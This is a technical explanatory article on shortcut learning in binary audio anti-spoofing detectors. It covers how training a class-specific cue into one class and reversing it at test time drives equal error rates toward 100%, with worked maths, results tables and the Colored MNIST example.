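# Label flipping under reversed interventions: what below-chance results reveal about spurious cues in binary classifiers

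## Detectors, chance level and spurious cues

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, such as genuine and fake voice recordings. It learns from labelled examples and can pick up any difference between the two classes, including one irrelevant to the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a difference by adding white noise to every fake recording in a training set and leaving the genuine ones unchanged. They then trained a neural network on this set. When the fake recordings in the test data also had the noise, the error rate was 0.01%. When the genuine recordings had it instead, the error rate was 99.95%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

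Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues, in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, had reported the same effect in 2023 and named it a label flip, meaning below-chance performance in which a detector's scores systematically favour the wrong class. A detector is a binary classifier that scores each input and compares the score with a threshold. No detector reaches an error rate near 100% by accident. To misclassify nearly all of some 70,000 test recordings, it has to separate the two classes almost perfectly and put each on the wrong side of the threshold.

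### Voice anti-spoofing

Both experiments come from voice anti-spoofing. A telephone bank may use automatic speaker verification, software that checks whether a caller's voice matches the account holder's. An attacker can try to fool this software with synthesised speech, speech converted to sound like another person's, or a replayed recording. Researchers call these attacks spoofs and real human speech bona fide. An anti-spoofing detector has to tell the two apart.

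The data come from the logical access part of a public benchmark described in *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019). "Logical access" means that the attacker feeds audio straight into the communication channel, so no loudspeaker, room or microphone affects it. The training set holds 2,580 bona fide utterances and 22,800 spoofs from six attack types, four of them text-to-speech systems and two voice-conversion systems. The evaluation set holds 7,355 bona fide utterances and 63,882 spoofs from thirteen types. Eleven of the thirteen do not occur in training, and the two sets share no speakers. However, all the speech comes from one corpus of English sentences recorded in one acoustically treated chamber.

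### Misses, false alarms and the equal error rate

To build a detector, a developer chooses a model with adjustable parameters and a loss function, which grows as the model's outputs on the training examples move away from the labels. An optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters until the loss is small. The trained model then gives each new recording a score. In anti-spoofing, a higher score means "more like bona fide", the positive class. The detector accepts recordings that score above the threshold as bona fide and rejects the rest.

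The detector can make two kinds of error. A miss is a bona fide recording that it rejects. Accepting a spoof is called a false alarm because bona fide speech is the positive class, though the name sounds odd in a security setting. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

Take ten recordings, five of each class. The bona fide ones score 10, 9, 8, 7 and 4, and the spoofs score 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The errors depend on where the threshold goes:

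| Threshold between scores | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 5 and 6 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 6 and 7 | 20% | 0% | 90% |
| 9 and 10 | 80% | 0% | 60% |

A bank might choose a low threshold to avoid turning customers away or a high one to prevent fraud. To compare detectors without deciding which error matters more, researchers use the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. Here it is 20%. Another common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the share of all bona fide–spoof pairs in which the bona fide recording has the higher score. Here, 23 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.92.

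Reversing the ranking gives the bona fide recordings scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the spoofs scores of 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. With the threshold between 5 and 6, the detector rejects four of the five bona fide recordings and accepts four of the five spoofs. Both error rates are 80%, so the EER is 80%, and the AUC drops to 0.08. If all five spoofs had scored higher than all five bona fide recordings, the EER would have been 100%.

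Accuracy can hide such a reversal. If the threshold is above every score, the reversed detector rejects everything and is still right for half of the recordings. The EER avoids this problem because it is measured at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. It is also unaffected by any shift that applies equally to all recordings. If a humming phone line lowered every score by three points, decisions at the old threshold would get worse, but the order of the scores, and therefore the EER, would stay the same. The 0.01% and 99.95% in the noise experiment are equal error rates, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain the gap between them.

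### Why 50% is the empty result

If a detector's scores are unrelated to the class, any threshold accepts the same share *p* of bona fide recordings as of spoofs. The false alarm rate is then *p* and the miss rate is 1 − *p*, so the two are equal only when *p* is one half. A detector that guesses therefore has an EER of 50%, apart from chance variation in a small sample.

At 100%, by contrast, every spoof scores above every bona fide recording, so swapping the two verdicts would give a perfect detector. If the classes are equally common and the detector errs at rate *e* in both, each verdict carries 1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) bits of information about the true class. This is one bit at *e* = 0 and *e* = 1, zero at *e* = 0.5, and about 0.28 bits at *e* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.8. The information is of little use to someone who does not know that the verdicts are reversed, and finding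 that out takes labelled test data or knowledge of how the data were made.

An EER of 50% means that the scores carry no information about the class, with one exception. If spoofs received the highest and lowest scores and bona fide speech received those in between, the EER could be 50% even though the scores were quite informative about the class. An EER of 50% therefore shows only that classification is no better than chance at the single threshold where the two error rates are equal.

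Bell curves show the same symmetry. Suppose the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, and let *d* be the bona fide mean minus the spoof mean, in standard deviations. The threshold with equal errors lies halfway between the means. In the appendix to their paper Sahidullah and colleagues give the resulting formula:

EER = Φ(−*d*/2)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A separation of *d* = 2 gives an EER of about 16%, *d* = 0 gives 50%, and *d* = −2 gives about 84%. Real scores need not be normal, but the formula helps interpret the noise experiment. An EER of 0.01% corresponds to class means 7.4 standard deviations apart in the right order, and an EER of 99.95% to means 6.6 standard deviations apart in the wrong order. Moving the noise reversed the order of the classes but kept them almost as far apart.

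### Core cues, spurious cues and shortcuts

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes core cues from spurious cues using photographs of cows, which tend to show grass as well. The animal's appearance is a core cue. It indicates the class because of what the class is, so it remains informative when the pictures come from a different source. The grass is a spurious cue, associated with the class only because of how people collected or processed the data. A classifier that depends on grass may miss a cow in a desert.

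Genuine and spurious cues are harder to tell apart in speech than in images, where one can point to the object being classified. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, distinguish traces that synthesis itself leaves in a waveform, such as phase anomalies, from features of a particular production pipeline, such as the amount of silence around the words or the peak volume. A benchmark samples only a few pipelines, so these features can correlate with the "spoof" label throughout. In the ASVspoof 2019 data, Rubio and colleagues found that measures of non-speech separated the classes strongly in both training and evaluation. A detector that relied on these measures would still do well on the benchmark, despite the new attacks and speakers in the evaluation set.

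That reliance is shortcut learning, in which a model depends on a spurious cue that works on its benchmark but fails when the cue's link to the class changes. Rubio and colleagues set two conditions for it. The cue must correlate with the label in the training data, and the model's internal representation must carry information about the cue beyond what the real traces of synthesis explain. Because the second condition concerns the model, finding a suspicious difference in a data set does not by itself show that any detector uses it. They also distinguish shortcut learning from domain shift, a change in outside conditions between training and use, such as a new telephone codec. Domain shift hurts almost any detector, including one that learned the right features.

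Many papers call a spurious cue a confounder. In causal inference, a confounder is a third factor that influences two others and so makes them vary together. The mechanism that produced a recording is a confounder in this sense, since it determines both the label and the pipeline's side effects. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that machine-learning researchers often use the word for the shortcut feature itself, and that some shortcuts involve no confounder in the causal sense. The noise experiment is an example, since no hidden factor ties the noise to the label and the experimenters added noise according to the label itself.

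Adding the noise was an intervention, a deliberate change to chosen data while the labels and everything else stay fixed. Sahidullah and colleagues keep the number of files, the model's architecture and the training recipe constant between runs, so they can trace a change in the scores to the change in the data. In an unaltered data set, noisy recordings may differ from clean ones in many other ways. But an intervention can also have unintended effects. Rubio and colleagues point out that processing a finished recording can mask the traces that synthesis left in it, though it cannot remove them. If errors rise after someone adds noise to test data, the detector may have relied on a shortcut, or the noise may have masked the traces of synthesis.

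In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported interventions of this kind on a horse. Hans seemed to read, count and do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. Shown cards with numbers on them, he was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when nobody present did. In blinders, he was right in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not. The cue was a slight, involuntary jerk of the questioner's head at the correct tap. Hans was usually wrong without this cue, but by moving it Pfungst could choose which wrong answer he gave. When Pfungst asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

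### Uneven conditions and uneven class sizes

Researchers use "imbalance" for two properties of a data set, and only one of them creates a spurious cue. Sahidullah and colleagues separate them by factoring the joint distribution of inputs *X* and labels *Y*:

P(X, Y) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

P(Y) gives the class sizes. ASVspoof 2019 has almost nine spoofs for every bona fide utterance, so accuracy is a poor measure. A detector that rejected every recording in the evaluation set would be right 89.7% of the time. The EER does not have this problem, because each of its two error rates counts errors within one class.

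A spurious cue is part of P(X | Y), the distribution of recordings within each class. If a dataset has 100 genuine and 900 fake recordings, with noise on one in ten of each, the noise does not help to identify the class, even though the class sizes are unequal. If it has 500 of each, with noise on all the fakes and none of the genuine recordings, the noise identifies the class perfectly. Collecting more genuine speech to balance the classes would not remove this cue. The interventions of Sahidullah and colleagues change P(X | Y) but not the class proportions, P(Y), so the swing from 0.01% to 99.95% is not due to a change in class sizes.

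### Label flips and label-flipping attacks

A label flip is different from a label-flipping attack, a term from computer security. In a label-flipping attack, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, an attacker changes the labels of some training examples to wrong ones and leaves the inputs as they are, so the model learns from false answers. In the experiments of Shim and colleagues, every label stays as the benchmark's makers assigned it, in training and in test. Only the audio changes, and the detector's predictions flip. The most similar attack in the survey by Zhao and colleagues is the clean-label attack, in which someone alters training inputs and keeps their labels. Adding noise to one class of a training set is the same kind of operation, but the experimenter does it openly, to find out what the detector will learn from it.

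## The experiment: treating one class in training and the other in testing

The experiment splits the benchmark into four subsets: the spoofed and bona fide recordings in the training set, and the same two classes in the test set. Shim and colleagues choose one intervention, such as adding noise, and for each subset apply it to every file or to none, which gives sixteen possible combinations. Their 2023 paper uses five of these, and Sahidullah and colleagues extended the set in 2026. The list below gives the main conditions, with "on" marking a treated subset.

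| Condition | Training spoofs | Training bona fide | Test spoofs | Test bona fide | Label in 2023 | Label in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | off | off | off | off | O | O |
| Fully treated | on | on | on | on | – | I |
| Mismatched, training only | on | on | off | off | – | Mtr |
| Mismatched, test only | off | off | on | on | – | Mte |
| Matched, bona fide | off | on | off | on | A | ITp |
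| Matched, spoof | on | off | on | off | B | ITn |
| Reversed, bona fide then spoof | off | on | on | off | C | IVpn |
| Reversed, spoof then bona fide | on | off | off | on | D | IVnp |

When the intervention is noise, the "reversed, spoof then bona fide" condition works as follows. The experimenters add noise to all the training spoofs, leave the bona fide training recordings clean, and train a detector. They then add noise to the bona fide test recordings and leave the test spoofs clean. The "matched, spoof" condition uses the same training data, but the noise goes on the test spoofs instead. One trained detector can therefore serve for both conditions, and any difference between the two error rates comes from the test audio. The two conditions with treated bona fide training speech form a pair in the same way.

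The fully treated condition is a control. Its error rate measures how much the noise hides the traces of synthesis, apart from any effect the noise has as a cue.

Shim and colleagues expected error rates to be lower than the original in the matched conditions and higher in the reversed conditions. An increase from 8% to 30% in the reversed conditions would have met that expectation, but a label flip is a much stronger result.

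### What stays the same

Sahidullah and colleagues keep the labels, file counts and architecture fixed for each detector, as well as the whole training procedure: the loss function, optimiser, number of training epochs, batch size, data augmentation and rule for selecting the final model. One experimenter runs all the tests of a given detector in one computing environment. Shim and colleagues save the altered recordings as 16-bit FLAC files, the benchmark's original format, so the file type does not reveal which recordings they altered.

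The benchmark also has a development set, which developers use to compare versions of a detector before the final test. According to Wang and colleagues, it holds 2,548 bona fide recordings and 22,296 spoofs made with the same six attack systems as the training spoofs. Shim and colleagues always treat it the same way as the training set. If the training spoofs are noisy, so are the development spoofs, and a detector that relies on noise will score very well on them. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the development results that the noise will switch classes in the final test.

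For each treated file, the experimenters draw a random setting *z* from a uniform distribution and compute the new waveform as *x′* = *f*(*x*; *z*), where *x* is the original waveform and *f* is the intervention. With noise, for example, *z* sets how loud the noise is compared with the speech. The random settings prevent a detector from memorising one exact noise level. Each experiment uses one type of intervention. The main conditions treat either all the files in a subset or none, although the 2026 paper also varies the treated share of the test files.

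### The five interventions

**MP3 compression.** The experimenters encode a recording as an MP3 at a random bit rate between 16 and 256 kilobits per second, then decode it to an ordinary waveform. The benchmark's recordings have 16,000 samples per second at 16 bits each, so uncompressed audio takes 256 kilobits per second. The range runs from severe compression to a rate that saves no space.

**White noise** is a steady hiss with equal power at all frequencies. The signal-to-noise ratio is random, between 0 and 30 decibels. At 0 decibels the noise is as powerful as the speech, and at 30 decibels it has a thousandth of the speech's power.

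**Loudness normalisation.** The experimenters multiply the whole waveform by a constant, which preserves its shape, to reach a random target loudness between −31 and −13 LUFS, a standard scale of perceived loudness. The loudest targets correspond to about eight times the amplitude of the quietest.

**Non-speech zeroing.** A simple energy-based detector divides the recording into 25-millisecond frames and marks each as speech or non-speech. The experimenters then replace a chosen proportion of the non-speech frames with exact zeros. They chose this intervention because of earlier reports that the two classes in ASVspoof 2019 differ in their non-speech segments. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) point out in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that silence in natural recordings is a series of small non-zero values containing faint background noise and traces of the microphone. A run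 of exact zeros is therefore unusual.

**µ-law coding**, used in digital telephony, stores each sample with far fewer levels than 16-bit audio. The levels are close together for quiet sounds and far apart for loud ones. The experimenters use 255 levels and then expand the signal again, which leaves small rounding errors. The method has no random setting, so every treated file goes through the same operation.

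Engineers often use such operations for data augmentation, distorting training recordings of both classes to make a detector more robust. Here the experimenters apply them to only one class, so the operations serve the opposite purpose.

### The detectors

The 2023 paper tests three detectors. The simplest uses two Gaussian mixture models (GMMs), which describe data as a blend of bell curves. One models bona fide speech and the other models spoofs, and the score compares how well each fits a recording. The inputs are linear frequency cepstral coefficients, which compactly describe the spectrum in each short stretch of sound using frequency bands of equal width. This detector was one of two official baselines for ASVspoof 2019.

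A light convolutional neural network (LCNN) takes the same coefficients but scans them with small learned filters, as if they were an image. It has also served as a baseline in the ASVspoof challenges.

The third detector, AASIST, works directly on about four seconds of raw waveform. Jung, Heo and colleagues introduced it in *AASIST* (2021). Its first layers turn the waveform into a map of frequency against time. The model then builds two graphs from the map, one whose nodes are frequency bands and one whose nodes are moments in time, and learns how much weight to give each pair of nodes. Joining the two graphs lets it respond to a flaw that occurs only in a certain band at a certain moment. The full model has 297,000 parameters. Shim and colleagues use a light version, AASIST-L, with 85,000. In Jung and colleagues' tests on the unaltered benchmark, the best runs reached EERs of 0.83% for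 the full model and 0.99% for AASIST-L.

Sahidullah and colleagues keep the GMM and add an augmented AASIST, trained on recordings distorted by a method called RawBoost. They drop the LCNN.

### Results for the Gaussian mixture model

On the original data, the GMM has an EER of 7.92%. The table gives its EERs, in per cent, when the experimenters intervene.

| Intervention | Fully treated | Matched, bona fide | Matched, spoof | Reversed, bona fide then spoof | Reversed, spoof then bona fide |
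|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 12.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.99 | 97.85 |
| White noise | 23.59 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 99.98 | 99.99 |
| Loudness normalisation | 8.22 | 7.61 | 7.83 | 8.44 | 9.00 |
| Non-speech zeroing | 31.79 | 2.40 | 0.57 | 81.67 | 90.53 |
| µ-law coding | 8.69 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 78.79 | 82.02 |

Four of the five interventions produce a label flip, whichever class carries the cue in training. At an EER of 99.99%, only about one of the 7,355 bona fide recordings and six of the 63,882 spoofs are classified correctly.

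Damage to the audio cannot explain this, as the µ-law results show most clearly. When every file goes through µ-law coding, the EER is 8.69%, less than one percentage point above the original, so the coding preserves nearly all the evidence that the GMM normally uses. Yet when only one class is coded in training and only the other in testing, the EER is about 80%. The detector's scores then follow the coding's rounding errors, even though the evidence of synthesis is still in the recordings.

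White noise raises the EER more, to 23.59% when every file has it. In the matched conditions, the same noise lowers the EER to almost zero. This improvement must come mainly from the noise marking the class, because a detector that classified noisy speech by its traces of synthesis would not become nearly perfect just because one class was clean.

The 2023 and 2026 papers report identical GMM figures for all the matched and reversed conditions, so the 2026 paper does not count as an independent replication of the GMM experiment. It does add a wider set of controls to the earlier results.

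### A duplicated column in the 2023 results

In the 2023 paper's results table, the columns for the LCNN and AASIST are identical in all 21 rows, to two decimal places. The same duplication appears in the preprint by Shim and colleagues. The two detectors take different inputs and have different architectures, so coincidence is not a credible explanation.

Other parts of the paper also contradict the table. According to the text, AASIST has the lowest error rate on the original data, but the table lists 1.39% for both networks. Shim and colleagues fit a regression model to each detector's scores, and its coefficients differ between the LCNN and AASIST. The table lists EERs of at least 94% for both networks with reversed MP3 and noise, but one network's figures are probably a copy of the other's.

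The duplicated column may belong to AASIST. *Beyond Silence*, a 2024 follow-up by Shim, Sahidullah and colleagues, also gives AASIST-L an EER of 1.39% on the original data, while two LCNN systems in the survey of results by Jung and colleagues had EERs of 1.92% and 2.76%. But this evidence covers only the first of the 21 rows. The GMM column and the 2026 table are a sounder basis for conclusions, and neither paper has usable results for the LCNN.

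### AASIST with RawBoost

Tak, Kamble and colleagues (2021), in *RawBoost*, designed their method for speech that has passed through telephone networks. It distorts training recordings in up to three ways:

- Filters weaken randomly chosen frequency bands and add harmonics, imitating the effects of encoding and transmission.
- Short disturbances, scaled to the signal, alter up to 10% of the samples, imitating faults such as clipping.
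- Steady background noise, filtered so that its power varies with frequency, covers the whole recording at a signal-to-noise ratio between 10 and 40 decibels.

The distortions apply to bona fide speech and spoofs alike, so they do not identify the class. On ASVspoof 2021, whose test recordings include telephone and internet transmission, the best combination cut the EER of an earlier detector from 9.50% to 5.31%.

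The 2026 table has no figure for augmented AASIST on untouched data, but *Beyond Silence* gives 1.59% for AASIST-L with RawBoost. Several other results for that detector are the same in the two papers, so the figure almost certainly belongs to the detector in the 2026 table. The EERs under intervention, again in per cent, are:

| Intervention | Fully treated | Matched, bona fide | Matched, spoof | Reversed, bona fide then spoof | Reversed, spoof then bona fide |
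|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 3.12 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 35.96 | 36.03 |
| White noise | 4.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 99.82 | 99.95 |
| Loudness normalisation | 2.98 | 2.20 | 1.32 | 7.79 | 9.88 |
| Non-speech zeroing | 1.62 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 1.90 | 27.06 |
| µ-law coding | 1.88 | 1.98 | 1.62 | 2.26 | 1.64 |

Only noise flips this detector's decisions. Reversed MP3 compression raises its EER to about 36%, more than twenty times the baseline, but the detector still performs better than chance. µ-law coding, which raised the GMM's EER to about 80%, has almost no effect.

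Small differences in the table should not carry much weight. Jung and colleagues trained an earlier detector, RawGAT-ST, several times, changing only the random starting point, and its EER ranged from 1.19% to 2.06%. Variation of that size could explain all the µ-law results except perhaps the 2.26%, but it is far too small to explain the results for reversed MP3 or noise.

It is hard to say how much of this robustness comes from RawBoost. The GMM differs from AASIST in almost every respect, so comparing their tables does not isolate the effect of the augmentation. Comparing AASIST with and without RawBoost would, but the only figures for AASIST without it under reversal are in the duplicated 2023 column. If that column does belong to AASIST, RawBoost lowered the EER from at least 94% to 36% for reversed MP3 and from more than 40% to about 2% for reversed µ-law coding. It made practically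 no difference for reversed noise, where the EER without augmentation was 99.98%.

The unaltered test sets in *Beyond Silence* provide independent evidence that RawBoost helps. It slightly raised the EER of AASIST-L on the 2019 data, from 1.39% to 1.59%, but nearly halved it on the 2021 logical access data, from 12.18% to 6.42%. The augmentation does make the detector more robust to transmission effects, but this robustness to ordinary variation did not protect it against a noise cue tied to one class.

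### Why the intervention and the detector matter

A planted cue is most useful to a detector when treated files are easy to tell from untreated ones. White noise works well because, as Tak and colleagues note, the benchmark's logical access data contain no ambient noise, so even a faint hiss is unusual. If every training spoof has the hiss and no bona fide recording does, the detector can predict the label more simply from the hiss than from the varied flaws of six synthesis systems.

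Loudness is a much weaker cue because untreated recordings also have a loudness, so a treated spoof with a target of −20 LUFS may be no louder than an untreated bona fide recording. Changing the loudness also leaves little for the GMM to detect, because multiplying a waveform by a constant adds the same amount to every band of its logarithmic spectrum, which changes only the coefficient for overall energy. In the reversed conditions, the GMM's EER rises by about one point at most.

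Loudness normalisation affects AASIST with RawBoost more than the GMM. Its EER rises from 1.59% to 7.79% and 9.88% when one class is normalised in training and the other in testing. Sahidullah and colleagues describe loudness normalisation as the less influential intervention overall. This fits the GMM, but for AASIST with RawBoost, µ-law coding has the smallest effect. AASIST receives the waveform itself, so it has direct access to amplitude, but neither paper tests whether this explains the difference.

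RawBoost may weaken a cue by applying similar distortions to both classes. Its filters remove parts of the spectrum, and so does MP3 compression, especially at low bit rates. A detector trained on both spoofs and bona fide recordings with missing bands should be less likely to treat such gaps as a sign of one class. Similarly, µ-law coding produces rounding errors that grow with the size of each sample, and RawBoost adds short disturbances proportional to the signal. These explanations are plausible but not established. Testing them would require training AASIST with each type of distortion separately and repeating the reversal.

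White noise may have escaped this effect because the augmentation included no steady noise. Tak and colleagues got their best result by combining the filters and short disturbances, and adding steady noise brought no further gain. *Beyond Silence* confusingly lists convolutive noise, multi-band filters and Hammerstein systems as three techniques, although in RawBoost the last two are components of the first. Taken literally, the list leaves out steady noise. If so, the detector was trained on no noisy bona fide recordings while it was learning to classify noisy recordings as spoofs.

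Even if the augmentation includes steady noise, the cue might survive because a detector could learn to distinguish the two kinds of noise. RawBoost's noise has an uneven spectrum and a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 10 decibels, while the planted noise is white and can be as powerful as the speech. Augmentation is likely to help most when its distortions closely resemble the cue, but a developer who does not know about the cue cannot choose distortions to match it.

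### Which class carries the cue in training

Both papers conclude that treating spoofs in training affects neural detectors more than treating bona fide speech does. The 2026 figures give this only limited support. For AASIST with RawBoost, the two reversed conditions differ by less than 0.2 points with MP3 or noise and by about two points with loudness. With µ-law coding, the small difference is in the opposite direction. The main evidence is non-speech zeroing, where the EER is 27.06% when the training spoofs are zeroed and 1.90% when the bona fide training recordings are.

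Silences in the benchmark's recordings may partly explain that gap. Müller and colleagues found that bona fide recordings have longer silences at the beginning and end than many of the spoofs, since text-to-speech systems usually produce speech without them. The intervention blanks a proportion of the non-speech frames, so a recording with more silence ends up with more zeros. If a detector has learned that zeros indicate a spoof, a blanked bona fide recording therefore contains a strong cue. In the opposite condition, the test spoofs have less silence to blank, so the cue is weaker.

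The detector also seems to have learned the cue less well from bona fide speech. In the matched conditions, zeros on the spoofs reduced the EER from 1.59% to 0.56%, but zeros on the bona fide recordings reduced it only to 1.33%. A weak cue at test time cannot explain the smaller reduction, because the bona fide test recordings have the longer silences.

The training recipe largely compensates for the difference in class size, which could otherwise be another explanation. Treating the training spoofs alters almost nine times as many files as treating the bona fide recordings, but *Beyond Silence* uses a loss function that gives each bona fide recording a weight of 0.9 and each spoof a weight of 0.1. Multiplying these weights by the number of recordings in each class gives totals of 2,322 for bona fide speech and 2,280 for spoofs.

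In the matched conditions, AASIST with RawBoost has a lower EER for all five interventions when the spoofs carry the cue than when the bona fide recordings do. *Beyond Silence* suggests a reason based on separate tests, in which detectors trained on untouched data already tended to classify degraded audio as fake. Adding a cue to the spoofs would reinforce that tendency, while adding the same cue to bona fide speech would work against it. Some of the five differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the GMM does not show the same pattern.

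## Why reversing the cue pushes accuracy below chance

Most detectors combine several kinds of evidence, so a reversed cue flips the label only if it outweighs the core evidence. That depends on how strongly each cue separates the classes and how much weight the detector learned to give it.

### A worked example with two cues

Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector measures a core cue and a spurious cue in each recording. Within each class, the two cues are independent and normally distributed with a variance of one. In the training data, the class averages are one standard deviation apart on the core cue and three apart on the spurious cue.

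The best linear detector for these data weights each cue in proportion to its separation:

score = core cue + 3 × spurious cue

In the matched condition, bona fide recordings average 1 unit higher on the core cue and 3 units higher on the spurious cue, so their scores average 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 points higher. Within each class, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, so the class means are *d* = 10/3.16 ≈ 3.16 standard deviations apart. The EER is Φ(−*d*/2), or about 6%.

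In the reversed condition, the spurious cue contributes −9 points instead of +9, so bona fide recordings score 8 points lower than spoofs on average, and the EER is 90%.

| Spurious cue in the test data | Separation of the scores | EER, both cues | EER, core cue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 3.16 | 6% | 31% |
| No difference between classes | 0.32 | 44% | 31% |
| Reversed | −2.53 | 90% | 31% |

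When the spurious cue no longer differs between the classes, it adds only noise, but the detector still gives it three times the weight of the core cue. This noise masks most of the core evidence, so the EER is 44%, above the 31% of a detector that uses the core cue alone but still below 50%.

The same steps give a general rule. If the core cue separates the classes by *a* standard deviations and the spurious cue by *b*, the optimal weights are *a* and *b*, and the separation of the scores is:

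matched: √(*a*² + *b*²)

reversed: (*a*² − *b*²) / √(*a*² + *b*²)

The scores flip when *b*² is greater than *a*². The separations are squared because each difference in the data is multiplied by the weight the detector learned from it.

The matched EER depends only on the sum of the squared separations, so it can't be used to tell which cue is stronger. If the core cue had a separation of 3 and the spurious cue a separation of 1, the matched EER would still be 6%, but the reversed EER would be only 10%.

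A partial reversal may not flip the scores. If the spurious cue's separation at test time is *r* times its training value, the scores flip only when *a*² + *rb*² is negative. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, *r* has to be below −1/9. Removing the cue sets *r* to zero, which can bring this detector close to chance but never below it.

The rule roughly predicts the Gaussian mixture model's results with µ-law coding, although that detector is not linear. Its EERs of 7.92% on the original data and 0.41% with matched coding of bona fide speech correspond to *a* = 2.8 and *b* = 4.5. With these values, the rule predicts a reversed EER of 87%, compared with the measured 79%.

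### Attraction, takeover and failure

The worked example assumes that the detector finds the optimal weights. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, instead derives the weights from a standard training procedure. The label *Y*, the core cue *Z* and the spurious cue *S* each take only the values +1 and −1. The cue–label correlation ρ is the average of *S* × *Y*, so the spurious cue agrees with the label in a share (1 + ρ)/2 of cases. A detector that follows it is wrong in all the others:

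error = (1 − ρ)/2

The error is 10% at ρ = 0.8, 50% at ρ = 0 and 90% at ρ = −0.8.

Li's detector computes the score *w*_Z *Z* + *w*_S *S* and uses its sign as the verdict. Because both cues have the same size, the one with the larger weight determines every verdict. Weights of 1.1 and 1.0 produce the same verdicts as 1.1 and 0. Training minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−*m*), where the margin *m* is the score multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the verdict is right. A ridge penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, keeps the weights finite.

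Li's first theorem covers a perfect core cue, *Z* = *Y*, and a training correlation strictly between 0 and 1. The spurious cue then receives a positive weight, but a smaller one than the core cue. In the proof, the margin is *u* = *w*_Z + *w*_S for training examples where the cues agree and *v* = *w*_Z − *w*_S where they disagree. The training objective splits into separate problems for *u* and *v*. Both have positive solutions, and *u* is larger because the cues agree in more examples. Since *v* is positive, the core cue has the larger weight, and since *u* exceeds *v*, the spurious cue's weight is positive.

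This detector makes no errors at any test correlation. However, its average margin is *w*_Z + ρ_test *w*_S, so reversing the cue still moves its correct predictions closer to the decision boundary on average.

The second theorem adds errors to the core cue, which now has a correlation of γ with the label. The two cues' errors are independent. If the training correlation of the spurious cue exceeds γ, the trained detector follows the spurious cue in every case. Li explains this by swapping the two weights:

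loss(*w*_Z, *w*_S) − loss(*w*_S, *w*_Z) = (ρ_train − γ)(*w*_Z − *w*_S)/2

When ρ_train is greater than γ, swapping the two weights in any detector that gives the core cue more weight than the spurious cue would lower its loss. The swap leaves the penalty unchanged, so training cannot produce such a detector.

These results separate several claims that are easy to run together:

| Claim | Condition in Li's model |
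|---|---|
| Training gives the spurious cue some weight | ρ_train > 0 |
| The spurious cue decides the verdicts | ρ_train > γ |
| The detector does worse than the core cue alone | ρ_train > γ and ρ_test < γ |
| The error exceeds 50% | ρ_train > γ and ρ_test < 0 |

Li illustrates the difference with a core correlation of 0.55 and a training correlation of 0.80 for the spurious cue. Following the core cue gives an error rate of 22.5% on any test set. Following the spurious cue gives an error rate of 15% if its test correlation is 0.70 and 65% if it is −0.30. In simulations with 20 to 600 training examples, the error rate stayed below 22.5% at a test correlation of 0.70, but at −0.30 it moved towards the above-chance error rate that the theorem predicts. The training data and procedure were the same in both cases.

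In both models, a flip therefore requires a negative test correlation. In Li's model, any negative value is enough once the spurious cue alone determines the prediction. In the bell-curve example, the core cue keeps some influence, so the reversal must be strong enough to outweigh it.

### Colored MNIST

A well-known image experiment fits Li's second theorem closely. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a data set called Colored MNIST to test a training method meant to avoid spurious cues. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and processed each image as follows:

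1. They assigned a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. They changed this label with a probability of 25% to get the final label. The shape of the digit therefore agrees with the final label only 75% of the time.
3. They coloured the digit red or green according to the final label, but with exceptions. In two training sets, 20% and 10% of the images got the other class's colour. In the test set, 90% did.

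Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average across the two training sets, and 10% of the time in the test set. In Li's terms, the core correlation is 0.5, and the spurious correlation is 0.7 in training and −0.8 in testing. Because the spurious correlation in training exceeds the core correlation, the model predicts that a detector will follow colour and be 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in testing.

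Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small neural network in the standard way. Over ten runs, its accuracy averaged 87.4% in training and 17.1% in testing. A network that saw only greyscale images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in testing, close to the 75% limit set by the changed labels.

When colour and shape disagree in the training sets, colour is right about 65% of the time, so no general rule based on these two cues can beat 85%. The network scored 2.4 points above that in training, which suggests that it also memorised some individual images. In testing, it scored 17.1% rather than the 10% predicted from following colour alone, so it must have gone against the colour for at least 7% of the images.

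Colour predicted the labels in these training data better than shape did, so minimising training error favoured colour. Colored MNIST therefore does not show that networks will rely on a spurious cue rather than an equally predictive core cue.

### When both cues fit the training data

The speech experiments pose that harder problem. AASIST with RawBoost classifies untouched recordings very well, yet reversed noise flips almost all its predictions. On the attacks used in training, its core evidence may separate the classes almost perfectly. Li's first theorem seems to imply that such a detector should be safe from this flipping.

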